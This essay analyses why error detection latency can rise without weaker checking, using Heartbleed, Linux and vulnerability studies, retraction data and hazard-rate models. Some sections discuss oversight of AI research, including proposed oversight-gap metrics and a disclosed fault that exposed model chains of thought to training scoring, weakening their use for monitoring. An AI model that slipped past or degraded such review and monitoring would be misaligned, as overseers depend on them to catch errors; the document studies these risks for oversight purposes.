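# Alternative explanations for rising error detection latency

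## What does it mean when errors take longer to discover?

Error detection latency is the time between making an error and discovering it. Software engineers measure it for bugs and security flaws, and people who study scientific publishing measure something similar for faulty papers. The error can be in any artifact, meaning a piece of work such as a program, a paper, a data analysis or a trained AI model. Latency can rise for several reasons, so a rise does not necessarily mean that people are getting worse at checking, which here includes both human review before release and human scrutiny afterwards. Readers often conclude that it does, and the conclusion has become more tempting as AI systems produce more of the work.

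Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software, is a useful example because people later reconstructed most of its dates. Schneier's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014) recounts that a German graduate student, one of OpenSSL's unpaid volunteers, made the mistake in 2011 and a British consultant approved the update. Thousands of large companies used the software, and nobody took the time to review the code after its release. Google's security team found the flaw around March 21, 2014, and reported it to OpenSSL on April 1. The Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently on April 3, according to a Sydney Morning Herald timeline summarised in bennyboy64's Slashdot post *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*. On April 7 the flaw became public and OpenSSL released a corrected version.

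Heartbleed was therefore introduced some day in 2011, discovered about March 21, 2014, reported on April 1 and fixed on April 7. Detection latency runs from introduction to discovery, so Heartbleed's was at least two years and eleven weeks. Measuring to the report or the fix instead would add only 11 or 17 days. Even the discovery date is uncertain. In the Herald's timeline, Google found the flaw "on or before" March 21, and an attacker could have found it a year earlier and kept silent without changing the public dates.

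Often nobody publishes the date an error was discovered. Copy Fail is a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that lets an ordinary user take control of a machine. Schaumann (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, a post to a security mailing list, traces the flaw to a change made in 2017. James (2026), in *Re*, a reply on the same list, gives the kernel version that introduced it and a version that fixed it. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* provides the later dates. A researcher at the security firm Theori, who had found the flaw partly with an AI-assisted scanner, reported it on March 23, 2026. Developers committed a fix on April 1, the flaw received its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities on April 22, and the public learned of it on April 29. An analyst can use these dates to compute the time to report, fix, cataloguing or publication, but has to guess the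 time to discovery.

### What published figures measure

Many published "latencies" and "lifetimes" end at one of those later dates. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, reports that a Linux bug lives 2.1 years on average "before discovery", based on more than 120,000 bugs. The script that produced this number measures the time from the change that introduced the bug to the change that fixed it. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) uses the same method for 8,048 bugs from OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs programs on generated inputs to find failures. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) also stops at the fix. These figures overstate detection latency by the time the repair took. The "lifetime" in *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) is even further from detection latency, because it matches the period in which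 a possibly unfixed flaw is publicly visible and so covers time after discovery.

Estimates of when an error was introduced can also be wrong. Security advisories often describe a flaw as affecting every version "at or before" some number. The *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), from the code-hosting company GitHub, counted all of those versions as affected, although programmers often made the mistake much closer to the time of the fix. GitHub acknowledged that its estimate of about four years from introduction to detection "likely skews long".

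In scientific publishing the choice of end date matters far more. *Retractions in Rheumatology* gives a median of 18 months from publication to retraction, but a retraction comes at the end of a journal's inquiry, which can be years after a reader or editor first saw the problem. Between November 2017 and April 2024, Shivantha, Au and colleagues wrote to editors and publishers about 891 suspect papers. By the end of that period 30% had received a decision, and the estimated median wait was 38 months (*Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, 2025). If a critic spotted a fabricated trial a month after publication and the journal took 38 months to retract it, the retraction date would suggest that the error went unnoticed for more than three years. The two medians are not directly comparable, since the 18 months cover only papers that journals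 retracted, while the 38 months also account for papers still waiting for an answer.

### Why the figure matters for AI

The concern about AI starts with how much it produces. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of output could overwhelm human oversight long before the content becomes too difficult for experts to understand. In the open-source AI projects they studied, human review comments per line of code fell by about half between early 2024 and mid-2026. The number of comments is only an indirect sign of attention, and the rate also fell for code with no detected AI use. Still, if reviewers look less closely at each line, they can miss errors they would once have caught, and those errors can remain in code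 that people use.

Some errors in AI development already go undetected for a long time. Anthropic disclosed that a technical fault had exposed about 8% of a model's chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to the scoring process used in training. Developers try to keep this reasoning out of scoring so that it stays useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that the fault went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models.

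*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" and proposes a way to measure it. The gap is the difference between how much oversight the research and development process needs and how much people achieve. Oversight here means understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. Capacity, meaning expertise, staff time and monitoring tools, affects the gap but does not determine it, since a company can have able reviewers and skip the review to save money. Automation could widen the gap because there is more to review per day, AI-made errors may be harder for people to notice, and researchers who stop working in the code may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot mistakes. It could also narrow the gap if it frees researchers for review, or if AI systems leave fuller logs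 than human workers do or make fewer errors.

Only one of their fourteen proposed metrics, the "oversight effectiveness retrospective", bears directly on detection latency. A company would randomly sample AI-generated outputs, such as proposed code changes, analyses of experiments and logs from monitoring a training run. For each output, it would record whether and how a human reviewed it and how much AI assisted the reviewer. It would also record any defects found, their severity, and whether they were found during review, after review but before production, or only in production. The company would then report, for each level of severity, the proportion of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to discover.

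Chan and colleagues rank this metric as the most laborious of those they recommend to companies for tracking oversight, and they describe several difficulties. People can usually agree on what counts as a defect in code, but reasonable experts disagree about defects in a scientific paper, and those may be found only long after publication. Outputs are often part human and part AI, so a company may need a system to identify which parts AI produced. Companies may also define defects and reviews differently. Detection depends on later testing, review and monitoring, which might be better at catching human errors than AI ones. Companies also have a reason to keep the results private, because the results could embarrass them.

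Chan and colleagues explain how to interpret a rise in the proportion of defective outputs, but not a rise in time to discovery. A higher proportion would suggest a wider oversight gap or, if the level of oversight has stayed constant, a greater need for oversight. Time to discovery doesn't work the same way. More thorough checking can raise the proportion, and it can also raise the time to discovery if it reaches old work.

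Bodkin and colleagues object instead that the metrics are lagging indicators, which Chan and colleagues concede about many of them. They also ask what value would show that automation had gone too far. They propose an audit in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to auditors without AI help, and dependent releases are paused if they can't. The objection about lag is especially strong for time to discovery. If reviewers miss an error in 2026 and it surfaces in 2029, its three-year latency enters the figures only in 2029, when the company may have already built several generations of models on the flawed work.

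### Hazards, cohorts and hidden errors

The hazard is the chance per unit of time that somebody finds an error that is still hidden. If 100 errors are hidden at the start of a month and people find 5 of them by its end, the hazard for that month is 5%. If it stays at 5%, people will find about 46% of a batch of new errors within a year (1 − 0.95¹²). This percentage is the batch's one-year detection rate. The average latency will eventually come to 20 months. Erosion of checking is a fall in the chance that human checkers catch an error of a given kind within a given time. If human checkers are the only ones looking and the hazard drops to 3% a month, the one-year detection rate falls to 31% and the average latency rises to about 33 months.

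An introduction cohort is all the errors made in the same period, whenever they are found. Heartbleed, for example, belongs to the 2011 cohort. A discovery-year average instead takes the errors found in one year and averages their latencies. If the errors found in 2014 had been hidden for one, two and nine years, the average for 2014 would be four years. Epidemiologists face the same choice when they measure the delay between infection and symptoms. In *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) recommend, where possible, following everyone infected in one period forward to their symptoms rather than taking everyone who fell ill in one period and looking back to their infection. The backward approach is convenient for studying errors because a year's list of fixed bugs or retracted papers supplies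 the sample at once.

Truncation means that some errors are missing from the record. Right truncation leaves out errors that nobody has found yet. Qu points out that a Linux bug introduced in 2022 cannot show a ten-year latency in 2026, so the average latency for recent bugs looks shorter than it will turn out to be. The distortion can be large. In the COVID-19 data that Charniga and colleagues cite, correcting for right truncation raised the average incubation period from 3.49 to 4.69 days. Left truncation leaves out errors that people found before the record began. Qu's data start in April 2005, when Linux moved to its present version-control system, so they omit a bug introduced in 2003 and fixed in 2004.

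The undiscovered stock is all the existing errors that nobody has found at a given moment. On March 1, 2014, it included Heartbleed, as far as anyone knows. Nobody can count the stock directly, but an organisation can get some idea of how well its reviewers would find these errors by planting known ones, called seeded errors, and counting how many they catch.

### Four ways the figure can rise

Errors may be taking longer to discover because artifacts have become older, which leaves more time for errors to go unnoticed, or more complex, which makes errors harder to see. Reporting rules may have changed, so that an organisation now logs old errors it used to leave out. Better tools may be finding old errors that had gone undetected. Or human checking may have weakened, so that the same kinds of errors now go unnoticed for longer.

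Better detection tools can uncover old errors. In one small example, OpenAI built a system to detect the same sort of training fault that Anthropic had disclosed, ran it over past training runs and found old cases, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

Sometimes average latency rises only because the mix of errors has changed, which statisticians call a composition effect. Suppose a team logs only website bugs, which take a year to find, and then starts logging firmware bugs as well, which take ten. The team's average latency rises, though neither kind of bug has become slower to find.

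Several explanations can hold at once, and in AI development they probably will. A company that hands most of its coding to AI may see its codebase grow, buy a new scanner and cut back on human review in the same year. The scanner would shorten the time it takes to discover errors it can recognise, reduced review would lengthen that time for the rest, and the company's average would combine both effects.

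The latency of an error found today also depends on how good checking was throughout the time it went undetected. If checking catches 5% of the remaining errors each month, about 16% last three years. If it catches 2% a month for two years and then 10% a month for the third, about 17% last that long. An error found at that point has a latency of three years in either case, although checking in the second case is now twice as good as in the first. Heartbleed fits the second pattern better. Its latency of more than two years built up while nobody was reviewing the code, and it could be recorded only after somebody did.

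## Can the average rise when checking has not changed?

Average detection latency can rise even when checking has not changed, because a young system has no old errors in it. Suppose programmers start a new system and make 100 errors a year from then on. Every hidden error has a hazard of discovery of 0.25 a year, regardless of its age or the year, so checking never gets better or worse. At that hazard, people find about 22% of a batch of errors within twelve months, slightly less than a quarter because the number still hidden shrinks. At the end of the first year, no discovered error can have a latency above one year. After twenty years, people are still finding a few of the early errors along with the new ones, so the average latency is much longer.

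### How the system's age enters the average

Let h be the hazard and T the age of the system, and consider the errors that programmers made τ years ago. A share e^(−hτ) of them is still hidden. People find hidden errors at the same rate whatever their age, so the number of errors they find today with latency τ is proportional to e^(−hτ). This holds for every τ up to T, and no error is older than T. The average latency is therefore the average of τ from 0 to T, with e^(−hτ) as the weight of each τ. The weights add up to (1 − e^(−hT))/h. The latencies, each multiplied by its weight, add up to (1 − e^(−hT))/h² − T·e^(−hT)/h. Dividing the weighted latencies by the weights gives:

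average latency of errors found at age T = 1/h − T/(e^(hT) − 1)

The number of errors per year cancels out. The term 1/h is the average latency of a batch of errors once people have found all of them, which is 4 years when h is 0.25. The other term is how far the average in a young system falls below that value, and it shrinks towards zero as the system ages.

| Age of system (years) | Errors found per year | Undiscovered stock | Average latency (years) |
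|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71 | 285 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 92 | 367 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 99 | 397 | 3.9 |

The average latency nearly doubles between year 5 and year 20, while the one-year detection rate stays at 22%. The number of errors found each year also rises, so an observer would see reviewers finding more errors, and older ones, even though they are just as effective as before.

A similar effect misled many readers of a chart that circulated in 2015, in which rap and hip-hop musicians appeared to die at about 30, half the age of musicians in most other genres. Calling Bullshit's *Musicians and mortality* points out that the genres were less than 40 years old, so the only rap musicians who had died were those who died young. Their average age at death will rise as the genres age, even if the risk of dying at any given age never changes.

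The ceiling of 4 years depends on old errors being as easy to find as new ones, but in practice they seem to be harder. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* tracks fixes to 53 releases of Linux and finds that, from about 200 days after a release, the total number of fixes grows roughly as the cube root of the time elapsed. At that pace, the elapsed time must grow nearly eightfold for the number of fixes to double. One plausible reason is that people find the easy errors first. Another, which Shape of Code raises, is that programmers delete or replace old code along with the mistakes in it. If every year's errors followed the cube-root curve from the start, the average latency would be about a quarter of the system's age, so it would never level off.

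### Growth can hide a decline in checking

Errors rarely arrive at a constant rate, because output rarely stays constant. If output and errors both grow at a rate g, programmers made e^(−gτ) times as many errors τ years ago as they make today. Multiplying the earlier weight by this factor gives e^(−(h+g)τ), which replaces h with h + g, so the average latency in an old system is 1/(h + g). With h at 0.25, the average is 4 years when output is constant and 2 years when output grows at a rate of 0.25, or about 28% a year. The average is lower with growth because more of the errors that people find are recent, even though they find no given error sooner.

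Epidemiologists have known this for some time. Park, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers*, derive the same weighting for the delay between infection and symptoms. In a growing epidemic, the people who fall ill on a given day mostly caught the disease recently, so delays measured back from symptoms are shorter than delays measured forward from infection. In a shrinking epidemic, they are longer. In COVID-19 data from China, earlier estimates of how many people each patient infected were too low by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6, partly because researchers had pooled delays from different phases of the outbreak. *Detecting changes in generation and serial intervals under varying pathogen biology* applies the same equation to declining outbreaks, with a negative growth rate. For errors, a decline in output of 0.05 a year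 would raise the average from 4 years towards 5.

Software output is growing much faster than 28% a year. The number of commits on GitHub, or saved changes to a project, rose sixfold in one year to 7.4 billion a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) links the record number of commits to developers building with AI agents. If errors also rose sixfold in a year, the average latency in an old system would fall from 4.0 to about 2.9 years over that year, with the hazard still at 0.25. Commits are a crude guide to errors, since an agent may split one change into many commits, but even a much smaller rise in errors would shorten the average noticeably.

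Growth can therefore hide a decline in checking. Suppose a company's output is steady and the hazard is 0.5 a year, so the average latency is 2 years. The company then hands more of its coding to AI. Output starts to grow at 0.25 a year, and the reviewers, with more to read, become half as likely to find any given error in a given time, so the hazard falls to 0.25. The average is now 1/(0.25 + 0.25), which is still 2 years. It also stays at 2 years throughout the changeover, because errors from before the change are more likely to survive than at the old hazard but make up a smaller fraction of all errors made, and the two effects cancel exactly.

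Checking has nonetheless become much worse. The one-year detection rate has dropped from 39% to 22%, and a batch of new errors will now take 4 years on average to be found instead of 2. If programmers were making 100 errors a year before the change, people were also finding 100 a year. Immediately after the change, people find only 50 a year. It takes almost three years for that number to return to 100, and by then programmers are making 200. A manager who saw fewer errors reported while latency stayed the same might well conclude that the code had improved.

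The two changes cancel exactly only because the growth rate rose by as much as the hazard fell. If output had grown at 0.5 a year, the average would eventually have dropped to 1.3 years, and checking would have seemed to improve. The two changes are also likely to happen together.

When growth stops, the average starts to rise. Suppose output at this company levels off and the hazard remains 0.25. The average latency rises from 2.0 years to 2.8 after five years and 3.5 after ten, approaching 4. An analyst who used the start of this rise to date the decline in checking would be wrong by years, because checking got worse when AI arrived and did not change during the rise. A company whose hazard had always been 0.25, with no decline in checking, would show almost the same rise if its output had grown at 0.25 a year for twenty years before levelling off.

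### Recent errors look quick to find

Growth in output distorts the average latency for each discovery year because the errors found in that year were introduced in years with different amounts of output. Grouping errors by the year they were introduced avoids this, but right truncation (the absence of errors not yet found) then biases the averages for recent years in the opposite direction.

The formula for a system of age T also gives the average latency of the errors found so far in a cohort that is T years old. At a hazard of 0.25, that average is 3.9 years for a 20-year-old cohort, 3.1 years for a 10-year-old cohort and 2.0 years for a 5-year-old cohort. For the same errors and unchanged reviewers, average latency falls towards the present when plotted by year of introduction but rises when plotted by year of discovery.

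Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, measured the time from publication to retraction, rather than to discovery of the error, for 2,047 retracted biomedical papers. The average fell when they grouped the papers by publication date, from 49.8 months for papers published up to 2002 to 23.8 months for later ones. It rose when they grouped the same papers by retraction date, from 29.6 months for retractions up to 2002 to 33.8 months for those in the following decade.

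Steen and colleagues concluded that journals were retracting papers faster and also reaching further back in time. They cautioned that many recent papers might still be retracted, which considerably weakens the claim about speed. They collected the data in May 2012, so a paper published after 2002 could have lasted at most nine years and four months before retraction, and a paper from 2010 could have lasted little more than two years. They estimated that about 17% of the papers that journals eventually retract have not yet been retracted five years after publication.

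Two research groups account for much of the rise by retraction date. In 2011 journals retracted 69 papers by Joachim Boldt and his associates after an average of 79.7 months, and 28 by Naoki Mori's group after an average of 56.4 months. Without those 97 papers, the later average would be about 31.3 months, and the rise would shrink from 4.2 months to 1.7. This isn't a clean correction, because the earlier period also had serial offenders. Still, a few fraud investigations can raise the average by months without any general change in how quickly readers notice a bad paper.

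The cohort bias has an even more striking effect in cancer research. *Retractions in cancer research*, a survey of 571 retracted papers, gives an average delay of almost 24 years for papers published before 1995, 7.3 years for those from 1995 to 2004, and 2.3 years for those from 2005 to 2014. This drop does not show that errors were corrected ten times faster, because the search for retractions ended around 2015 and even the oldest papers in the latest group could not have had a delay of much more than ten years.

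Right truncation biases the average most in young, fast-growing records. Charniga and colleagues cite work showing that it can halve the estimated average delay when an epidemic grows quickly and the delays are long. Similarly, most AI-written code is only a year or two old, so any error found in it has a short latency, while human-written code contains errors that are decades old. Comparing the two averages would make errors in AI-written code seem much easier to find.

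A fair comparison needs code of the same age. *Will It Survive?* (2026), a study of how long code from AI agents lasts before somebody modifies it, follows each piece from the day it joined the project and compares AI and human code from the same period. It also includes code that nobody has modified yet, treating its final lifetime as unknown. The study observed every piece for at least five months, which is long enough for rapid rewrites but short for errors that take years to surface.

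Other studies of the same question follow the code for anything from three days to about a year, and their conclusions conflict. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) name the length of this period as one of nine choices that could explain the conflict. They ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same 854,139 lines. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and the nine choices changed the size of the difference much more than its direction. For Devin, an agent that works autonomously, whether a difference appeared depended on the method. These studies count every modification, including new features, so they don't measure error detection directly.

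### Twenty years of Linux bugs

Linux has one of the longest public records of errors and their fixes, and Qu computed the average latency of its bugs for two sets of fixes. The 9,876 bugs that developers fixed in 2025 had an average latency of 2.8 years. When she included every traceable fix since 2005, the sample grew to 125,183 bugs and the average fell to 2.1 years, her headline figure. The median also fell, from 1.0 year to 0.7, and the share of bugs that had lasted five years or more fell from 19.4% to 13.5%.

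Qu concluded that the 2025 sample was biased because it combined new bugs with very old ones that developers had finally found. The 2.8-year average covers only bugs found in 2025, when the system was mature, while the 2.1-year average also includes bugs found in earlier years, when the bugs available to find were younger. The record begins in April 2005, so a bug fixed in 2015 could have a latency of at most ten years, and one fixed in 2025 could have a latency of twenty. Both averages are correct for the bugs they cover, but comparing them cannot establish that detection has deteriorated by a third.

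Some parts of Linux differ much more than others between the two calculations:

| Part of Linux | Fixes from 2025 (years) | All fixes (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Networking | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| File systems | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Network drivers | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Graphics (GPU) | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The formula explains why graphics bugs have the same average in both columns. When people find bugs quickly, the average gets close to its final value within a few years, and the system's age then makes little difference. An average of 1.4 years implies a hazard of about 0.7 a year, and at that rate the average for a five-year-old system is within about two months of its final value.

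The simple formula is not enough for the other rows. Developers began tagging fixes in their present form only in 2013, so nearly all the recorded fixes come from years when the record was already more than eight years old. With a constant hazard and a steady supply of bugs, an average of 2.8 years in 2025 would imply about 2.7 years for all fixes together, not 2.1, so ageing with a constant hazard explains little of the gap. The cube-root pattern in Shape of Code's analysis fits better, implying that the average for all fixes is about 74% of the 2025 average. Qu's ratio is 75%. The close match is partly luck, because the cube-root curve leaves out the burst of fixes soon after a release and so greatly overstates the averages themselves. Still, the whole gap could have arisen simply because the system is getting older and its remaining bugs are harder to find.

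In networking, however, the average for all fixes is only 56% of the 2025 average, a wider gap than either pattern of ageing implies. Qu attributes this to developers working through a backlog of very old networking bugs in 2025. One of them, a memory leak, dated from August 2006 and took about 20 minutes to reproduce by running a particular test in a loop. If Qu is right, the 5.2 years reflect an unusually productive search of old code.

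When Qu's bugs are grouped by the year they were introduced, average latency falls instead of rising, from 1.7 years for bugs from 2018 to 0.8 for bugs from 2022. A constant hazard that matched the 2025 average would give 2.3 and 1.4 years, because developers had about seven and a half years to find the 2018 bugs and only three and a half to find the 2022 ones. Those averages are too high, but they differ by the same 0.9 years, so better checking isn't needed to explain the drop. Qu considers the one-year detection rate a fairer comparison. It rose from 54% to 69%, which she attributes mainly to better tools. If she is right, developers were finding new bugs faster while the average latency of the bugs they fixed was high.

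Truncation distorts the number of bugs as well as their latency. Corbet (2022), in *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history*, counted the bugs that each Linux release introduced and the older bugs that it fixed. Fixes outnumbered new bugs from release 5.1 onwards, an apparent improvement, but Corbet warned that the counts of new bugs in recent releases were "clearly too low" because developers had not found most of them yet. Older releases had settled at around 1,200 to 1,400 bugs each. Corbet thought that if recent releases eventually reach the same level, developers might still be fixing more bugs than they introduce.

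Qu's data have other limits that affect the averages. Only about 28% of the commits that mention a fix carry a usable tag, and those probably describe the more serious bugs. Some of the recorded bugs are theoretical problems that nobody has triggered. The data leave out fixes that vendors made only in their own versions of Linux, and they use author dates, which can mislead if a change was revised later. The longest latency in the data, 20.7 years, is the full length of the record. Developers who trace a bug to code older than April 2005 can only point to the first commit in the archive, so the bug with the longest latency may well be older than 20.7 years.

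The record also contains only bugs that got past review. Qu (2026) notes in *Who Writes the Bugs?* that Linux developers discuss and reject proposed changes by email, and that errors they catch there never enter the data. If reviewers began to let through simple mistakes that users then reported within days, the average latency would fall even though checking had become worse.

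## Do longer-lived and more complex artifacts explain the rise?

Latency was already rising before AI agents wrote much code, and longer-lived code explains part of that rise. The best evidence comes from Alexopoulos and colleagues, who studied 5,914 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in 11 open-source projects such as Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL. These flaws stayed in the code for an average of 1,501 days, about four years, before developers fixed them. The average rose by about 43 days with each later year of fixes, in data that end in 2020.

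Latency rose clearly in Linux, Chromium and the Apache web server, and it also rose in OpenSSL, PHP, Postgres and QEMU, though with less data. Firefox, Wireshark, Tcpdump and FFmpeg showed no trend. If programmers everywhere had become worse at checking, latency should have risen in the last four as well.

A more recent rise occurred in package ecosystems, the public libraries from which programmers download ready-made code. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports that the average time between the first vulnerable release and the first fixed one in these ecosystems has grown by 85% in recent years.

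### How the researchers dated the errors

Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated when a vulnerability entered the code by working back from its fix. They looked up the date of the last change to each line that the fix removed and each line next to those it added. This usually gave several dates, which they averaged, giving more weight to changes that came up more often.

The researchers tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had already traced by hand. It overestimated latency by 117 days on average, against a true mean of 1,248 days. An earlier method, which took the most recent candidate date, underestimated latency by 347 days. Estimates for single vulnerabilities were often wrong by years, so the researchers reported only averages over at least 20 vulnerabilities. The method reproduced trends well. For Linux, it estimated that latency rose by 163 days a year, compared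 with 155 using the hand-traced dates.

The Linux figure is still too high, because the hand-traced set leaves out vulnerabilities that go back to the archive's first commit, in April 2005. No latency in the set can therefore exceed the archive's age. With a steady supply of errors and a constant hazard of 0.2 a year, this limit alone would raise the average from 2.4 years in 2011 to 4.2 in 2020, or 73 days a year. Kees Cook's *Security bug lifetime* (2016) used the same Ubuntu records but included such vulnerabilities, dating them from the start of the archive. Its 557 vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2016 had an average lifetime of roughly five years, the same as Corbet found in 2010.

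### Older code and longer latency

Alexopoulos and colleagues also measured code age in four projects. For each year, they took the code as it stood on July 1 and recorded the time since each line's last change. Code age and latency rose together in Linux, Chromium and the Apache web server, and both declined slightly in Firefox.

Longer-lived code can raise error detection latency because programmers who replace code also remove its errors, a point Shape of Code raised for Linux. If an old system has steady output, people find each hidden error at a rate of 0.15 a year, and programmers replace code at a rate of 0.10 a year, then hidden errors disappear at a combined rate of 0.25 a year. The errors that people find have an average latency of 4 years, and the code is 10 years old on average. If the replacement rate falls to 0.05 a year, the code's average age climbs towards 20 years and the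 average latency towards 5, even though checking hasn't changed and people still find between 13% and 14% of new errors within a year.

The same could happen with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues found that code from supervised agents tended to outlast human-written code, so its errors could surface later.

However, ageing has a fairly weak effect. In the example, ten extra years of code age add only one year of latency, so the gap between code age and latency widens. Alexopoulos and colleagues saw this gap widen in Chromium, but it stayed about the same in most projects. If code age goes from 10 years to 13 and latency from 4 to 7, the model implies that the hazard has fallen from 0.15 to about 0.07, which longer-lived code alone would not cause.

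The remaining errors may be harder to find, as the slowing pace of Linux fixes suggests. People may also search old code less. Alexopoulos and colleagues doubt this, because they don't believe vulnerability hunters treat old and even older code very differently. Qu suspects they do, at least in Linux networking, where the core code dates from the mid-2000s and, because it works, few developers still review it. Records of how much effort went into searching code of each age could settle this, but the vulnerability databases don't contain them.

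### Two readings of a rising average

Alexopoulos and colleagues considered an optimistic and a pessimistic explanation for rising latency. In the optimistic one, developers fix vulnerabilities faster than they introduce them, so fewer new ones remain to be found and a growing share of those found are old. Corbet had reported in 2010 that a prominent kernel developer held this view and credited new analysis tools with uncovering ancient flaws. In the pessimistic one, developers introduce vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fix them, and latency rises because the codebase is ageing.

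Another possibility, raised by martinfick (2010), a reader of Corbet's article *Kernel vulnerabilities*, is that finding mostly old bugs means developers are doing a poor job of finding the new ones. An analyst worried that checking is eroding would have the same concern today.

Alexopoulos and colleagues favoured the pessimistic explanation because of the distribution of latencies, which was roughly exponential. This means that the number of vulnerabilities falls by a constant proportion with each extra year of latency. They argued that a shortage of new vulnerabilities would leave fewer short latencies and change this shape. When they compared fixes up to 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2020, the mean latency grew but the distribution stayed exponential.

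This argument works if the number of new errors falls suddenly. Suppose the hazard of detection is 0.25 a year and programmers began making half as many errors five years ago. The average latency rises from 4 years to 5.1, and about 55% of the errors found today are less than five years old. In an exponential distribution with the same average, 62% would be less than five years old, so a large enough sample would show the difference.

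If the number of new errors falls gradually at a steady rate, average latency rises, as it does when output declines, but the distribution stays exactly exponential. The unchanged shape is therefore also compatible with the optimistic explanation. The comparison would also have trouble detecting a sudden change, because each group includes all the fixes from earlier groups, which dilute the effect of new ones.

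More generally, if errors grow at a rate g, programmers replace code at a rate d and the hazard is h, the average latency in an old system is 1/(h + d + g). An average of 1,501 days means the three rates add up to 0.243 a year. If the average rose by 43 days a year for ten years, they would add up to 0.189. Weaker checking could explain the drop, but so could slower replacement of code or slower growth in errors, and latencies would be exponentially distributed in all three cases.

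The exponential shape isn't universal either. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) finds that it only roughly fits two collections of Java and Python bugs. A reader who plotted Cook's Linux data found that vulnerabilities were fixed most often in their first year and next most often in their eighth.

### An earlier case: OpenBSD

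Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, found support for the optimistic explanation in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritise security. They followed it for seven and a half years from the release of version 2.3 in May 1998. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 (62%) were already in the code when the study period began.

They considered whether the old code was worse than the new or simply made up most of the system. They favoured the second explanation because 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since version 2.3. Averaged over all fifteen versions, however, old code made up about 74% of the lines, so it had somewhat fewer reported vulnerabilities than its size would suggest. Some of the newer code provided security functions such as encryption, which may have attracted extra scrutiny.

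Reports of the old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Their latency had to rise over the same period, because no new vulnerabilities were joining the group and the remaining ones were getting older. Any reported after May 2005 had been in the code for at least seven years. Developers were probably reducing OpenBSD's stock of old flaws, even though latency alone would have suggested that the system was getting worse.

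"Probably" is needed because Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking. Fewer reports could also mean fewer searchers.

### Do some kinds of error hide longer?

Complexity can lengthen latency by making errors harder to notice. In Qu's Linux data, race conditions took an average of 5.1 years to find, compared with 2.2 years for null dereferences. A race condition appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, which may occur once in a million runs. A null dereference is an attempt to use a memory address that points to nothing, and it often crashes the program immediately.

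Qu's data contain about four null dereferences for every race condition, so the average time to find a bug of either type is 2.8 years. If race conditions became as common as null dereferences, that average would rise to almost 3.7 years with no change in how long either type takes to find.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also found differences between types when they combined all 11 projects, but the differences disappeared within individual projects. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses when the data are split into groups.

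For example, suppose every error takes 2 years to find in project A and 7 years in project B. Of 100 memory errors, 80 are in A and 20 in B, so their average latency is 3 years. Of 100 timing errors, 20 are in A and 80 in B, so their average is 6 years. Timing errors appear twice as hard to find because most of them are in the slower project, even though both kinds of error take the same time to find within each project.

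Something similar happened in the real data, where the average latencies in days were:

| Type of vulnerability | All projects | Firefox | Chromium | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding practice (e.g. infinite loops) | 1,761 | 715 | 647 | 1,859 |
| Memory and resources | 1,634 | 1,303 | 770 | 1,757 |
| Concurrency (including races) | 1,604 | 1,170 | 597 | 1,905 |
| Security measures | 1,384 | 1,285 | 736 | 1,661 |
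| Input validation | 1,354 | 1,409 | 688 | 1,535 |

Coding-practice errors have the longest latency overall and input-validation errors the shortest, but the two swap places in Firefox. The differences between error types were not statistically significant in any of the three projects. Alexopoulos and colleagues concluded that, within a project, all types seem about equally hard to find after release.

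Qu's figures all come from Linux, so differences between projects can't explain them, but differences between parts of Linux might if race conditions are concentrated in parts where every kind of bug takes longer to find. Her bug types are also rough, since she assigned them from keywords in the descriptions of fixes.

Both results can still be right. Alexopoulos and colleagues put null dereferences in the same broad category as several memory errors that Qu found to last longer, which could hide the contrast she saw. They also studied only catalogued vulnerabilities, whereas Qu included ordinary bugs, many of which cause a visible crash and so get fixed quickly. Concurrency errors also had the longest latency in Alexopoulos and colleagues' Linux data, though the gap was small. A shift towards subtler errors would probably raise average latency, at least for ordinary bugs.

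### Is AI making code more complex?

The evidence that AI makes code more complex is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose management had set a target of doubling output with AI. The extra pull requests, or proposed code changes, were larger than before and more often contained new features or bug fixes. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment.

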